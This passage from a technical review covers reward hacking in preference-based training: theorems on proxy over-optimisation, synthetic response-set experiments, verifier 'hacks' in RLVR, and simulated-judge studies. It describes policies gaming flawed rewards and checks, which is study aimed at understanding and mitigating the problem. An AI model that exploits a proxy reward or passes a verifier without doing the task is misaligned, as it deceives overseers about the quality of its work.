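Khalaf and colleagues use the term *hacking threshold* for the strength of selection beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising. Their theorem covers methods with one adjustable strength θ, such as n in best-of-n, and a true reward that is bounded, non-negative and a function of the proxy score x. It has two conditions:

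- For any two strengths, the density at the higher strength divided by the density at the lower one must rise strictly with x.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to θ must be continuous and strictly increasing in x.

Best-of-n satisfies both conditions when the scores are uniformly distributed. The ratio of the densities for two values of n is proportional to x raised to the difference between them, and the derivative of the log density with respect to n is 1/n + ln x. By the theorem, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as n increases.

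The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows true reward to improve throughout, to decline throughout, or to fall first and then rise. It is also too general as stated. Suppose true reward is 1 for scores from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0.98 to 0.99, and zero elsewhere. Under best-of-n, its expected value rises from 0.110 at n = 1 to 0.120 at n = 2, falls to 0.075 at n = 6, rises to 0.252 at n = 70, and then falls towards zero, so it changes direction three times. The theorem's conclusion holds when true reward has a single peak, as in the worked example.

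For a range failure, the relationship between the proxy and true reward matters most among the highest-scoring responses. If true reward falls smoothly there as the proxy rises, a large enough n lowers expected true reward. The opening case fits this pattern because the one-term reward model gives its highest scores to the longest answers.

#### Experiments with generated text

Khalaf and colleagues also tested selection on language-model output. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and treated another model's scores as the true reward. They then made a faulty proxy by reversing its relationship to the true reward among the top-scoring responses, starting at the 80th, 85th, 90th or 95th percentile. As n increased, true performance under best-of-n rose and then fell. A method that picks among the n responses at random but favours high scores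 reduced this loss. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 per cent, a well-tuned version of this method achieved about 10 per cent higher expected reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50.

The researchers built the reversal into that proxy, so the experiment cannot show whether real comparisons would produce one. In a second experiment, they trained proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model labelled these in place of human judges, and some versions had 25 per cent label noise added. The researchers then used the proxies to select among 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Hacking appeared in some runs, and where the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all. The training pairs were random draws from the same model's responses, with no deliberate restriction of range, so these failures came from small proxy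 models, limited data and noisy labels.

### General theorems about imperfect proxies

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. Their theorem relies on expected reward being linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a policy chooses among answers of 100, 300 and 2,000 words. Their proxy rewards are 0.5, 1.5 and 10, and their true utilities are 0.5, 1.5 and 9. Moving 1 percentage point of probability from 300 words to 2,000, and 8 percentage points from 300 words to 100, raises expected proxy reward by 0.005 and lowers expected true utility by 0.005. The pair is therefore hackable, even though the answers have the same order under both measures.

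A sensible optimiser would not need to make that change, since always writing 2,000 words is best by both measures. Peaked utility gives the 2,000-word answer −7 points, so the obvious way to raise proxy reward lowers true utility. Moving 1 percentage point of probability from 300 words to 2,000 raises expected proxy reward by 0.085 and lowers expected true utility by the same amount. Both cases are hackable by definition, but ordinary optimisation lowers true utility only in the peaked case.

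Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for a restricted set of policies if the set contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it. Examples of such sets are the policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed margin of the best, the nearly deterministic policies, and the policies within a given KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every response some probability. A KL limit, however tight, therefore cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable, although it can limit the loss.

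A finite set of policies, by contrast, always allows some useful unhackable proxies. If the developer can choose only among three policies, which always write 100, 300 and 2,000 words respectively, the first pair of rewards above is unhackable because both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

#### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, each with a lower limit. People want more of each, but increasing one uses up resources that the others need. The proxy rises with some attributes and leaves out the rest. In their example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality, but its designers also care about content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility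 rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from the attributes that the proxy omits.

One theorem shows that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit. If one were above its limit, the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. A second theorem shows that optimisation ends below any chosen level of utility, provided that the lower limit of an omitted attribute is low enough. This theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach that level and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the lower limits, is compact, which here means closed and bounded.

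Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much depends on that last proviso. Suppose utility is x + y, the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, x and y cannot be negative, and the proxy is x alone. Optimising the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so utility is about 4.25. That is worse than at a starting point of x = y = 3, where utility is 6, but better than at x = y = 2, where it is 4. The compactness condition also rules out any utility function that has a minimum, although Neth shows that proxies can fail in much the same way when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

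The model fits cases where a reward model ignores a feature because the two answers in a pair never differed in it. If answers have a fixed maximum length and the reward model gives no weight to sources, a policy might drop the sources to make room for something that raises the score. The model fits the opening case less well, because there the proxy does measure length, and people object to the length of the 2,000-word answer even if it contains everything else they want.

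### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the possible gain in true reward to the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K. They assume a large collection of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, and neither does whoever chooses the pairs to compare. For any policy based on the comparisons, the expected gain over the base policy is at most

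σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The budget alone limits the gain to σ√(2K), because a policy close to one that ignores reward cannot concentrate strongly on the best responses. The data limit the gain separately. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about uncompared responses, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The policy can at most find the best suitable response among those compared, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws.

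With 10,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the data limit is about 3.3σ, and increasing the budget beyond 5.3 nats cannot raise it. A million comparisons raise the limit to only about 4.5σ. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve a gain within a constant factor of the upper bound. Their method picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair.

The bounds concern missing comparisons in general. Responses in the model have no length or other features, so the comparisons have no range to cover, and comparing two responses gives no information about a third. An uncompared response is average in expectation, so a policy that moves to it misses a possible gain but does no worse than the base policy. In the opening case, however, the reward model extrapolates from short answers to long ones, and under peaked utility the long ones are far worse than average. The bounds therefore suggest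 a reason to allow more divergence as the data grow, but a developer whose comparisons all stop at 300 words could not safely use them to decide how much to allow.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to as many as 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average true reward over all values of n. For the smallest proxy model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than the √(ln M) curve when the labels were noisy. The results are good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

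All the training responses came from the same language model, and the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of more comparisons of the same kind, but not how much a developer would gain by using the same number of comparisons to cover a wider range of answers.

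## Experiments on finite synthetic response sets

To measure the effect of a narrow comparison range, a researcher has to change the range and keep everything else the same. This is hard with real text because nobody knows exactly how good each answer is, short and long answers differ in more than length, and a bad result may come from noisy labels or an unlucky training run. A *finite synthetic response set* avoids these problems. It is a short, complete list of artificial responses, each described by a few numbers, and the experimenter decides in advance how good each response is.

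### The method

An experiment of this kind has seven steps:

1. List the responses and give each one a value for every feature. Response 7 might stand for an answer of 700 words, but the calculation needs only the number.
2. Write down a utility for every response. This is the *designed utility*, and it plays the part of true utility.
3. Choose which pairs to compare. To study range failure, take them from only one part of a feature's range.
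4. Simulate the labels. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference in designed utility into the probability that one response beats the other. The experimenter can draw a limited number of choices at random, or use the probabilities themselves, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels.
5. Fit a reward model to the labels by maximum likelihood.
6. Choose a reference policy and a value of β, and calculate the optimal policy with the exponential tilt. This is easy because the normalising constant Z is a sum of only a few terms.
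7. Average the designed utility over the policy's probabilities, and compare the result with the average under the reference policy.

With unlimited labels, every step after the third is exact, so a fall in average utility cannot come from label noise, chance variation in which responses the policy samples, or a training run that stops early or becomes unstable. Optimisation alone cannot cause it either, because a policy that optimises designed utility directly never has a lower average than the reference policy. The cause must be a difference between the fitted reward and designed utility, and the experimenter can trace it by changing the pairs or the form of the reward model and repeating the calculation.

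The exact policy is the one an ideal optimiser would reach if it could set the probability of every response separately. Real training adjusts parameters that affect many responses at once, so it can behave differently.

### Eleven responses

The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment. Eleven responses each have a different whole-number value of a feature a, from 0 to 10, which might represent length. Their utility is defined as U = a − a²/8, which peaks at 2 when a = 4, then falls to zero at a = 8 and −2.5 at a = 10. Raters compare all ten pairs of responses with a from 0 to 4 equally often. In every pair they see, the response with the higher a is better.

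The reward model is a straight line, r = w · a. Fitting it is a logistic regression on differences in a, which is the one-feature case of the general result that Liu and colleagues describe. With unlimited labels, the best slope solves

Σ d · (σ(ΔU) − σ(w · d)) = 0,

where the sum runs over the ten pairs, d is the difference in a between the two responses, and ΔU is the difference in their utility. The solution is w ≈ 0.49.

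| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed utility | 0 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0 | −1.13 | −2.50 |
| Fitted reward | 0 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.39 | 4.88 |

The fitted reward ranks all ten pairs correctly, so it would appear highly accurate on further comparisons from the same range. Its predicted probabilities are less accurate. Raters prefer a = 1 to a = 0 in 71 per cent of comparisons and a = 4 to a = 3 in 53 per cent, but the straight line predicts 62 per cent for both.

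Suppose that each extra unit of a halves a response's probability under the reference policy. About half its responses then have a = 0, and only 3 per cent have a above 4. Optimisation multiplies the relative probability by exp(0.49/β) for each unit of a. The results depend strongly on β:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of responses with a above 4 | Expected proxy reward | Expected utility | Expected utility if the reward were correct |
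|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 3% | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 24% | 1.35 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 0.705 | 1.75 | 54% | 2.44 | 0.63 | 1.35 |
| 0.41 | 4.90 | 95% | 4.15 | −0.96 | 1.64 |
| Approaching 0 | 7.62 | 100% | 4.88 | −2.50 | 2.00 |

Light optimisation raises expected utility, which peaks at about 0.92 when β is 1.1, even though nearly a quarter of the policy's responses are then outside the comparison range. Some of these untested responses are good, because a = 5 is as useful as a = 3, and a = 6 is as useful as a = 2. The policy also writes fewer responses with a = 0, which have no value.

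At a β of about 0.705, the increase in reward from each response to the next almost exactly offsets the halving of probability in the reference policy, so all eleven responses are about equally likely and expected utility has returned to its starting value. Below that β, the responses that were rarest at the start become the most common, and as β approaches zero the policy always writes a = 10. The expected proxy reward rises throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the fall in expected utility.

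When the reward equals designed utility, expected utility rises all the way to 2 over the same values of β, as the last column shows. The fitted reward would also have been harmless if the policy could write only responses with a ≤ 4, because the straight line is highest at a = 4 within that range, and that is the best response.

### Range, form and number of labels

The example combines a narrow range with a reward model that cannot bend. To separate the two, the experimenter can let raters compare all 55 pairs of responses from 0 to 10, or give the reward model a second term so that r = b₁a + b₂a². With unlimited labels, the four combinations give these results:

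| Pairs compared | Reward model | Compared pairs ranked correctly | Response chosen as β approaches 0 | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 4 | Linear | 10 of 10 | a = 10 | −2.5 |
| a from 0 to 10 | Linear | 35 of 51 | a = 0 | 0 |
| a from 0 to 4 | Quadratic | 10 of 10 | a = 4 | 2 |
| a from 0 to 10 | Quadratic | 51 of 51 | a = 4 | 2 |

The counts for the full range leave out four pairs whose responses have equal utility.

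A linear reward model cannot represent a peak, even when it learns from comparisons across the whole range. The steep losses at high values of a outweigh the gains at low values, so the fitted slope becomes about −0.16. Any optimisation then moves the policy towards as little of the feature as possible and lowers expected utility from 0.63 towards zero. That is still much better than the −2.5 reached with the narrow linear model, although the full-range model misranks 16 of the pairs it learned from and the narrow model misranks none. The full-range model misranks all ten narrow pairs, so a developer who tested both models only on narrow comparisons would choose the more harmful one.

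The quadratic model succeeds even with narrow comparisons because the labels contain evidence of the curve, and unlimited labels determine both coefficients exactly. It also depends on the designed utility being quadratic everywhere. If utility followed the same curve up to a = 4 and then rose steadily to a = 10, the narrow labels would be identical and the model would still choose 4, but the best response would be 10.

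A limited number of labels introduces sampling error. Suppose the raters make 100 comparisons, ten for each narrow pair. The true curvature b₂ is −0.125, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.087. Under the usual large-sample approximation, the estimate has the wrong sign in about 8 per cent of datasets. The fitted curve then bends upwards, and the policy moves towards a = 10. In other datasets the curvature has the right sign but is too weak, so the predicted peak lies near or beyond the end of the list. Altogether, the fitted reward is highest at a = 10 in about 14 per cent of datasets.

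More labels help the quadratic model. With 1,000 narrow comparisons, its standard error falls to about 0.028, and a = 10 comes out highest in fewer than one dataset in 1,000. Spreading just 100 comparisons evenly over all 55 pairs gives a similar standard error, about 0.027. For the linear model fitted to narrow pairs, extra labels only make the estimate of a misleading slope more precise. Even with 100 comparisons, the slope is 0.49 with a standard error of about 0.11, so a = 10 almost always comes out highest.

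A reward model can therefore make up for a narrow range of feedback if its form is suitable and there are enough labels to estimate it. If the form is unsuitable, no number of labels is enough.

These results show that a narrow range can cause the failure without biased raters, label noise or a faulty optimiser. They can't be used to estimate how often the failure occurs in practice, because the experimenter chooses the utility, the pairs and the reference policy. Identifying the features that a language model's reward would extrapolate requires tests on a real reward model.

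### Experiments that change which responses raters compare

In the example, the experimenter restricts the data on purpose, but random sampling can also leave out rare responses. If all 200 responses in 100 comparisons came from the example's reference policy, the chance that at least one had a = 10 would be about 9 per cent.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies the choice of pairs using synthetic items with known rewards. The experiments simulate Bradley–Terry labels and use a reference policy that strongly favours some items, to imitate the output of a language model. When the reference policy is very uneven and the differences in reward are weak, concentrating on the items it produces most often is ineffective. Choosing pairs for the information they provide about the reward leads to a much better policy.

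This result is similar to the earlier point about sampling error, where each comparison across the full range was worth about ten narrow ones. However, the experiment contrasts common and rare items, not the lower and upper parts of a feature's range. The synthetic setting also follows the theoretical model exactly, so the reward model has the right form. The experiment therefore tests how efficiently different pairs reveal a reward that the learner can represent, as in the quadratic rows of the table.

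*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) varies the coverage of comparisons more directly. Its possible actions are the corners of a cube, each identified by a combination of plus and minus signs. The four corners with the same first sign form one face. A parameter δ, between 0 and ½, controls how often a comparison pairs actions from opposite faces. The true reward is linear in known features, and the experimenters can add a nuisance term that affects the absolute level of reward.

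A method that learns only from differences between actions has an advantage over one that predicts absolute rewards because it ignores that nuisance term. But it can do badly when the data rarely compare the actions that matter, even though its model has the right form. As δ approaches zero, the first sign hardly ever differs within a pair, much as praise never differed within a pair in the earlier example. The experiment thus reduces contrast along one feature without cutting off the feature's range. Both signs still appear in the data, and a reward model has no region beyond them to extrapolate into.

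#### Comparisons between the best response and another

Developers often create comparisons by drawing several responses and pairing the best with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse the reward that a model learns from such pairs. They assume a finite set of responses and a known order of quality. In the simplest version, the chosen response is the best of N draws and the rejected response is a separate random draw. With unlimited data, the learned reward is

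r(y) = ln(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + a constant for each prompt,

where P_base(y) is the probability of drawing y once and P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of N draws. This reward ranks all responses in the correct order, provided that the base distribution gives them some probability.

Differences in reward between responses need not match differences in quality. If every response is individually rare, the reward is approximately (N − 1) · ln F plus a constant, where F is the response's percentile in the base distribution. A response at the 90th percentile then scores 0.59 points more than one at the 50th when N is 2, and 4.1 points more when N is 8, whatever their utilities. In a synthetic experiment, the method of building pairs can therefore change the fitted reward even if the designed utility stays the same. During optimisation, a larger difference in reward has the same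 effect as a smaller β.

Increasing N has two opposing effects on learning from limited data. It increases the differences between chosen and rejected responses, so each comparison is more informative. But it also clusters the chosen responses near the top of the quality range, which leaves fewer comparisons involving intermediate responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful. They also find that the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of the base distribution that lies between them in quality. A developer can therefore widen that gap by generating more responses whose quality falls between the two.

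They narrow the range of quality, whereas the eleven-response example narrows the range of a feature. Both ranges can narrow at once if length and quality rise together among the sampled responses. Their analysis stops once the reward has been learned, so it does not show how a policy optimised against that reward would behave.

### A response that nobody compares

Zeng and colleagues give an even smaller example, taken from earlier work, with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference policy assigns probability 0.5 to each of y₁ and y₂ and 0 to y₃. The only comparison is between y₁ and y₂, and y₁ wins.

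They use the example to compare ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of a response and adjusts the policy so that preferred responses have higher rewards than rejected ones. Here, the loss depends only on the probabilities of y₁ and y₂. It is lowest when y₂ has zero probability and y₁ has any probability above zero, so a policy that writes y₃ 99 per cent of the time and y₁ the rest fits the comparison perfectly.

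Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty puts all the probability on y₁. Its optimal policy cannot produce y₃ because the reference policy never does. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should not use DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

The example isolates the effect of missing coverage. The responses have no features, so nothing extrapolates from y₁ and y₂ to y₃, and DPO may or may not shift probability to y₃. In the eleven-response example, by contrast, the fitted reward pushes the policy toward a = 10. Reinforcement learning avoids y₃ here only because the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero.

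### A proxy set by hand

Some synthetic experiments start with a faulty reward and use no comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses eight responses with six features each. The true and proxy rewards both give the first three features a weight of 1, but the true reward gives the other three a weight of −0.1 and the proxy gives them 0.4. Responses 1 to 3 are good and responses 4 to 6 are bad, and all six use only the first three features. Responses 7 and 8 use only the last three, so their true reward is always minus a quarter of their proxy reward. Their features are large enough to give them the two highest proxy rewards.

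The policy starts by choosing each of the eight responses with equal probability. At each step, the researchers calculate the exact expected gradient, so there is no sampling noise. With an ordinary policy-gradient method, the policy ends up choosing responses 7 and 8, and true reward collapses.

The experimenters set the weight of 0.4 themselves, so the experiment tests how an error affects optimisation, not how the error arises. Fitting a reward to comparisons would not necessarily produce this error. If raters compared only responses 1 to 6, the last three features would never differ within a pair, so a linear model that started with zero weights on them would keep them at zero, as with praise earlier. Responses 7 and 8 would then score zero, below the good responses, and the policy would not choose them. An error like this needs another cause, such as pretraining, different starting weights,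 or comparisons in which these features vary together with something raters value.

#### Reducing the weight of fragile updates

Ono and colleagues use the example to test a remedy, which they call SignCert-PO. In the training method they build on, the *advantage* of a response is its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. For a reward model with a linear final layer, the smallest change in that layer's weights that could reverse the sign is

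Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the model's internal representation of the response and h̄ is the group's average. The method multiplies each update by 1 − ε/Δ. If Δ is large, the update hardly changes. If Δ is below the threshold ε, the update changes direction.

Responses 7 and 8 have large advantages but are far from the group's average representation, which gives them the smallest values of Δ. The method suppresses them and reaches the highest true reward of the three methods tested. A penalty based on a single worst-case reward for the whole group helps less, even at the best of the 20 strengths tried.

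This depends on harmful responses being unusual in some direction that the good ones do not share. The eleven-response example has only one direction. The advantage is 0.49 times the difference between a response's a and the group's average, and the distance in the denominator is that same difference. Δ is therefore 0.49 for every response that differs from the average, so the method cannot distinguish a = 10 from the others. Ono and colleagues set ε at a quantile of the Δ values in each batch, which here would also be 0.49, so every update would be multiplied by zero. A real reward model has many more directions, and 2,000-word answers may well be unusual in several of them, but the formula does not guarantee this.

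Ono and colleagues also tested the method on language models, this time with proxy models trained on comparisons. A stronger model took the place of human judges, labelling pairs of responses from the starting policy and later scoring the results. When a model with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, 16 per cent of its summaries beat human-written ones before reinforcement learning, 21 per cent after ordinary training and 60 per cent after training with SignCert-PO. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50 per cent, the level of guessing, during ordinary training but stayed at around 60 per cent with SignCert-PO.

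The advantage did not hold in every test. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, ordinary training reached 67 per cent and SignCert-PO 66 per cent, while a competing method reached 78 per cent. When the researchers reduced the KL coefficient to 0.001, neither ordinary training nor SignCert-PO prevented a collapse in the smaller model. They also chose every method's settings using win rates measured with the stronger model, which a developer with only the proxy would not have. The growing errors in sign show that the situation built into the eight-response example can arise with a learned reward, but they do not show that a narrow range causes it, because the researchers varied the number of comparisons and not the range of any feature.

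### A fixed verifier and shared policy parameters

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a synthetic response set with a fixed reward rather than a learned one. It studies *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automated check gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The set contains eight prompts with 48 responses each. For each prompt, 16 responses are correct, 16 are wrong but pass the check (*hacks*), and 16 fail it. Correct responses and hacks both receive a reward of 1.

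This error would not lower the number of correct responses with the exact solution used in the eleven-response example. The exponential tilt multiplies the probabilities of correct responses and hacks by the same factor, so if 30 per cent of passing responses are hacks at the start, 30 per cent are hacks at the end. Correct responses therefore become more common whenever passing responses do.

Moya and colleagues obtain a different result because their policy has only four adjustable parameters, which all the responses share. Each response has four features, and raising a parameter makes every response with more of the corresponding feature more likely. On average, correct responses have feature values of (1, −1, 0, 0) and hacks (1, 1, 0, 0). The policy follows the exact gradient of the probability of passing, and the researchers calculate how the balance between hacks and correct responses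 changes. At the start of training, the odds of a hack relative to a correct response rise if

4q − 2(1 + μ) > 0,

where q is the share of hacks among passing responses and μ is the average second feature of the responses that fail.

The first term grows with q because common hacks contribute more to the gradient. The second term depends on the responses that fail. Moving away from failures also moves the policy towards hacks if the failures resemble correct responses in the second feature, and towards correct responses if they resemble hacks.

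In the main experiment, two thirds of responses pass at the start and μ is −0.5. Initial q values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 then give left-hand sides of −0.6, 0.2 and 1.0, respectively. With q at 0.1, correctness improved together with the reward. With q at 0.3, correctness improved at first and then declined, and with q at 0.5 it declined throughout the recorded training. The researchers also kept q at 0.3 and changed only the failing responses. Correctness then started to decline early when μ was −1.5, but rose throughout the plotted range when μ was 0.5.

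These results limit what the eleven-response calculation can predict about training. A language model also shares parameters among its responses, so updates that favour 300-word answers over short ones could make 2,000-word answers more or less likely before the policy has sampled and scored many of them. The exact optimum shows which policy the objective favours, but the path towards it depends on how the policy generalises from one response to another.

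Moya and colleagues repeated the calculation with separate gradient steps to check that their results did not depend on treating training as a continuous process. At the largest step size, the probabilities and log odds differed between the two calculations by about 0.01 on average across random versions of the set, and smaller steps reduced the difference.

#### What extra labels add

The verifier gives the same reward to correct responses and hacks, so they cannot be told apart by its scores. Moya and colleagues demonstrate this by swapping the names of the two groups. The training record stays identical, but every reduction in hacks becomes a reduction in correct responses. A regularisation method that used only the verifier's scores sometimes reduced hacks while preserving correct responses under one naming, but never under both at the same moment. The same problem arises with rising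 and peaked utility, which also produce the same data as each other.

Labels from outside the verifier can distinguish hacks from correct responses when both pass. In the researchers' method, an audit reveals whether a response that passed is correct. The training update then reduces the probability of the hacks that audits have found, but leaves out the part of that change that would affect how quickly the total probability of passing grows. In a version of the synthetic set with a neural policy, this method reduced hacks and increased correct responses.

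Moya and colleagues also tested the method on a language model with 500 million parameters. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct responses, hacks and failures, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. On new prompts, 99.4 per cent of its responses passed the check, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the researchers audited every passing response during training, 97.2 per cent of responses to new prompts were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the passing responses gave 95.2 per cent. The audits worked because they covered the responses the model was producing as it trained and checked the digits the verifier ignored.

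## Experiments with simulated judges

In the experiments on listed responses, the researcher invents both the responses and their utility. A more realistic design takes the responses from a language model or a simulated physical system and uses a *simulated judge*, a program that can apply a standard of quality to any of them. The judge labels the data for the reward model and later scores the optimised policy. People could do both jobs, but tracking quality throughout training takes a very large number of judgements, and every new run needs more.

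The simplest simulated judge is a fixed rule, which is always right because it defines what counts as good. Few interesting tasks have such a rule, so for open-ended text researchers usually use a *gold reward model*, a large reward model that stands in for human judgement. It can score any response, but it was itself trained on a limited set of comparisons.

### A navigation task with a known goal

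In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) simulated the user with a fixed rule. Their agent moves around a square and should reach a small goal region in the lower left while avoiding a trap in the upper right. The simulated user labels a position as good inside the goal, unsafe inside the trap and neutral everywhere else. Four small neural networks learn to predict these labels. Good positions are worth 1 point, unsafe ones −10 and neutral ones 0, and the learned reward is the average of these values weighted by the predicted probabilities.

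The first labels came from a few demonstrations that started in the lower left corner and ended at the goal. Along these paths, positions changed from neutral to good as the agent moved up and to the right. The labels fit a small goal region, but they also fit a reward that stays high all the way to the opposite corner. The networks wrongly extrapolated high reward to positions past the goal, which are like answers longer than 300 words in the opening case.

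To find such errors, Reddy and colleagues calculated which positions had the highest predicted reward and asked the simulated user to label them. The first were in the upper right corner, far from the demonstrations. The user labelled them neutral, and after a few more queries the positions with the highest predicted reward clustered inside the goal. The method, ReQueST, also selects positions where the networks disagree, positions with low predicted reward, and positions far from those already labelled. The user can label a position without the agent visiting it.

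Two baseline methods collected labels only at positions that the agent reached from the lower left corner, either by moving at random or by following the current reward model. Their reward models kept predicting high rewards past the goal. Following the reward model did not correct the error, perhaps because the predicted reward cannot exceed 1, so an agent already at the goal has little to gain by moving on. When the researchers moved the starting point to the upper right corner, the baseline agents never completed the task and failed to avoid the trap 75 per cent of the time, while the ReQueST agent never entered it.

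The researchers also measured each reward model's *false-positive rate*, the share of neutral or unsafe positions it classified as good. The test positions came from 100 expert paths and 100 random ones, so they were not limited to places the baselines had labelled. Reddy and colleagues plot these rates without stating their values. ReQueST's rate falls until its model rarely makes this mistake, and the baselines do significantly worse.

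The graphs compare the methods at equal numbers of labels, so the difference cannot come from extra data. It could still come from ReQueST's choice of informative queries rather than from wider coverage. But when the researchers labelled random positions from the whole square, the reward model did not have the baselines' blind spot, although it learned more slowly than with ReQueST. Leaving out the highest-reward queries did not hurt performance in this task, presumably because the other queries also reached the far side of the square. Wide coverage therefore seems to have mattered more than any particular way of finding the error.

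When the agent started in the lower left corner, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. The baselines' errors about the rest of the square had little effect because the agent did not need to go there. This matches the earlier result that a wrong extrapolation is harmless if the policy stays inside the range.

Of the experiments with simulated judges, this one is closest to the opening case. The judge is right everywhere, the early labels cover only part of the space, the learned reward extrapolates in the wrong direction, and labels from the missing region correct it. However, the user labels single positions instead of comparing two, and position in a square is much simpler than text. Reddy and colleagues also tested ReQueST on a car-racing game with images. Queries that ignored realism were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when it used only realistic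 queries. A search for text with extreme scores could have the same problem, because people may be unable to judge the text it finds.

### A large reward model in place of raters

For language, Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on training with human feedback. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the researchers always labelled the answer with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one. They labelled 100,000 pairs, set aside 10 per cent for validation, and used the rest to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

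The gold score typically rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- For best-of-n, the gain is d(α − γd).
- For reinforcement learning, the gain is d(α − γ ln d).

The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and γ determines how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2γ) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where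 its slope is infinite.

With 90,000 training comparisons, optimising against larger proxy models produced higher gold scores, which fell less under further optimisation. The constants changed smoothly with model size, though α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. Every proxy learned from the same comparisons, so the improvement with size did not depend on wider coverage. Similarly, in the eleven-response example, a quadratic reward model succeeded with the same narrow comparisons on which a linear one failed.

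More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance on the validation comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement over training once.

#### What the rise and fall shows about range

Ordinary noise cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. If X is the gold reward and Z the noise, a response with proxy reward p has an expected gold reward of

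E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected gold reward by half a point, so the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline requires either a different kind of noise or another type of Goodhart effect.

One possible explanation is that the proxy reward model extrapolates badly. It was trained on comparisons of answers from a policy that had not yet been optimised against the proxy, and reinforcement learning then moved the policy away from that starting point. The researchers varied the size of the proxy, the number of comparisons, the size of the policy, the optimisation method and the KL penalty, but they did not restrict the range of any feature or check which features of the high-scoring answers lay outside the range covered by the comparisons.

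The effect of more comparisons is also ambiguous, because a larger sample both contains more rare responses and gives more precise estimates. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to add comparisons without adding new kinds of answer. Aouad and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier work on over-optimisation often takes the proxy as given and does not examine how much divergence the proxy's training data can support.

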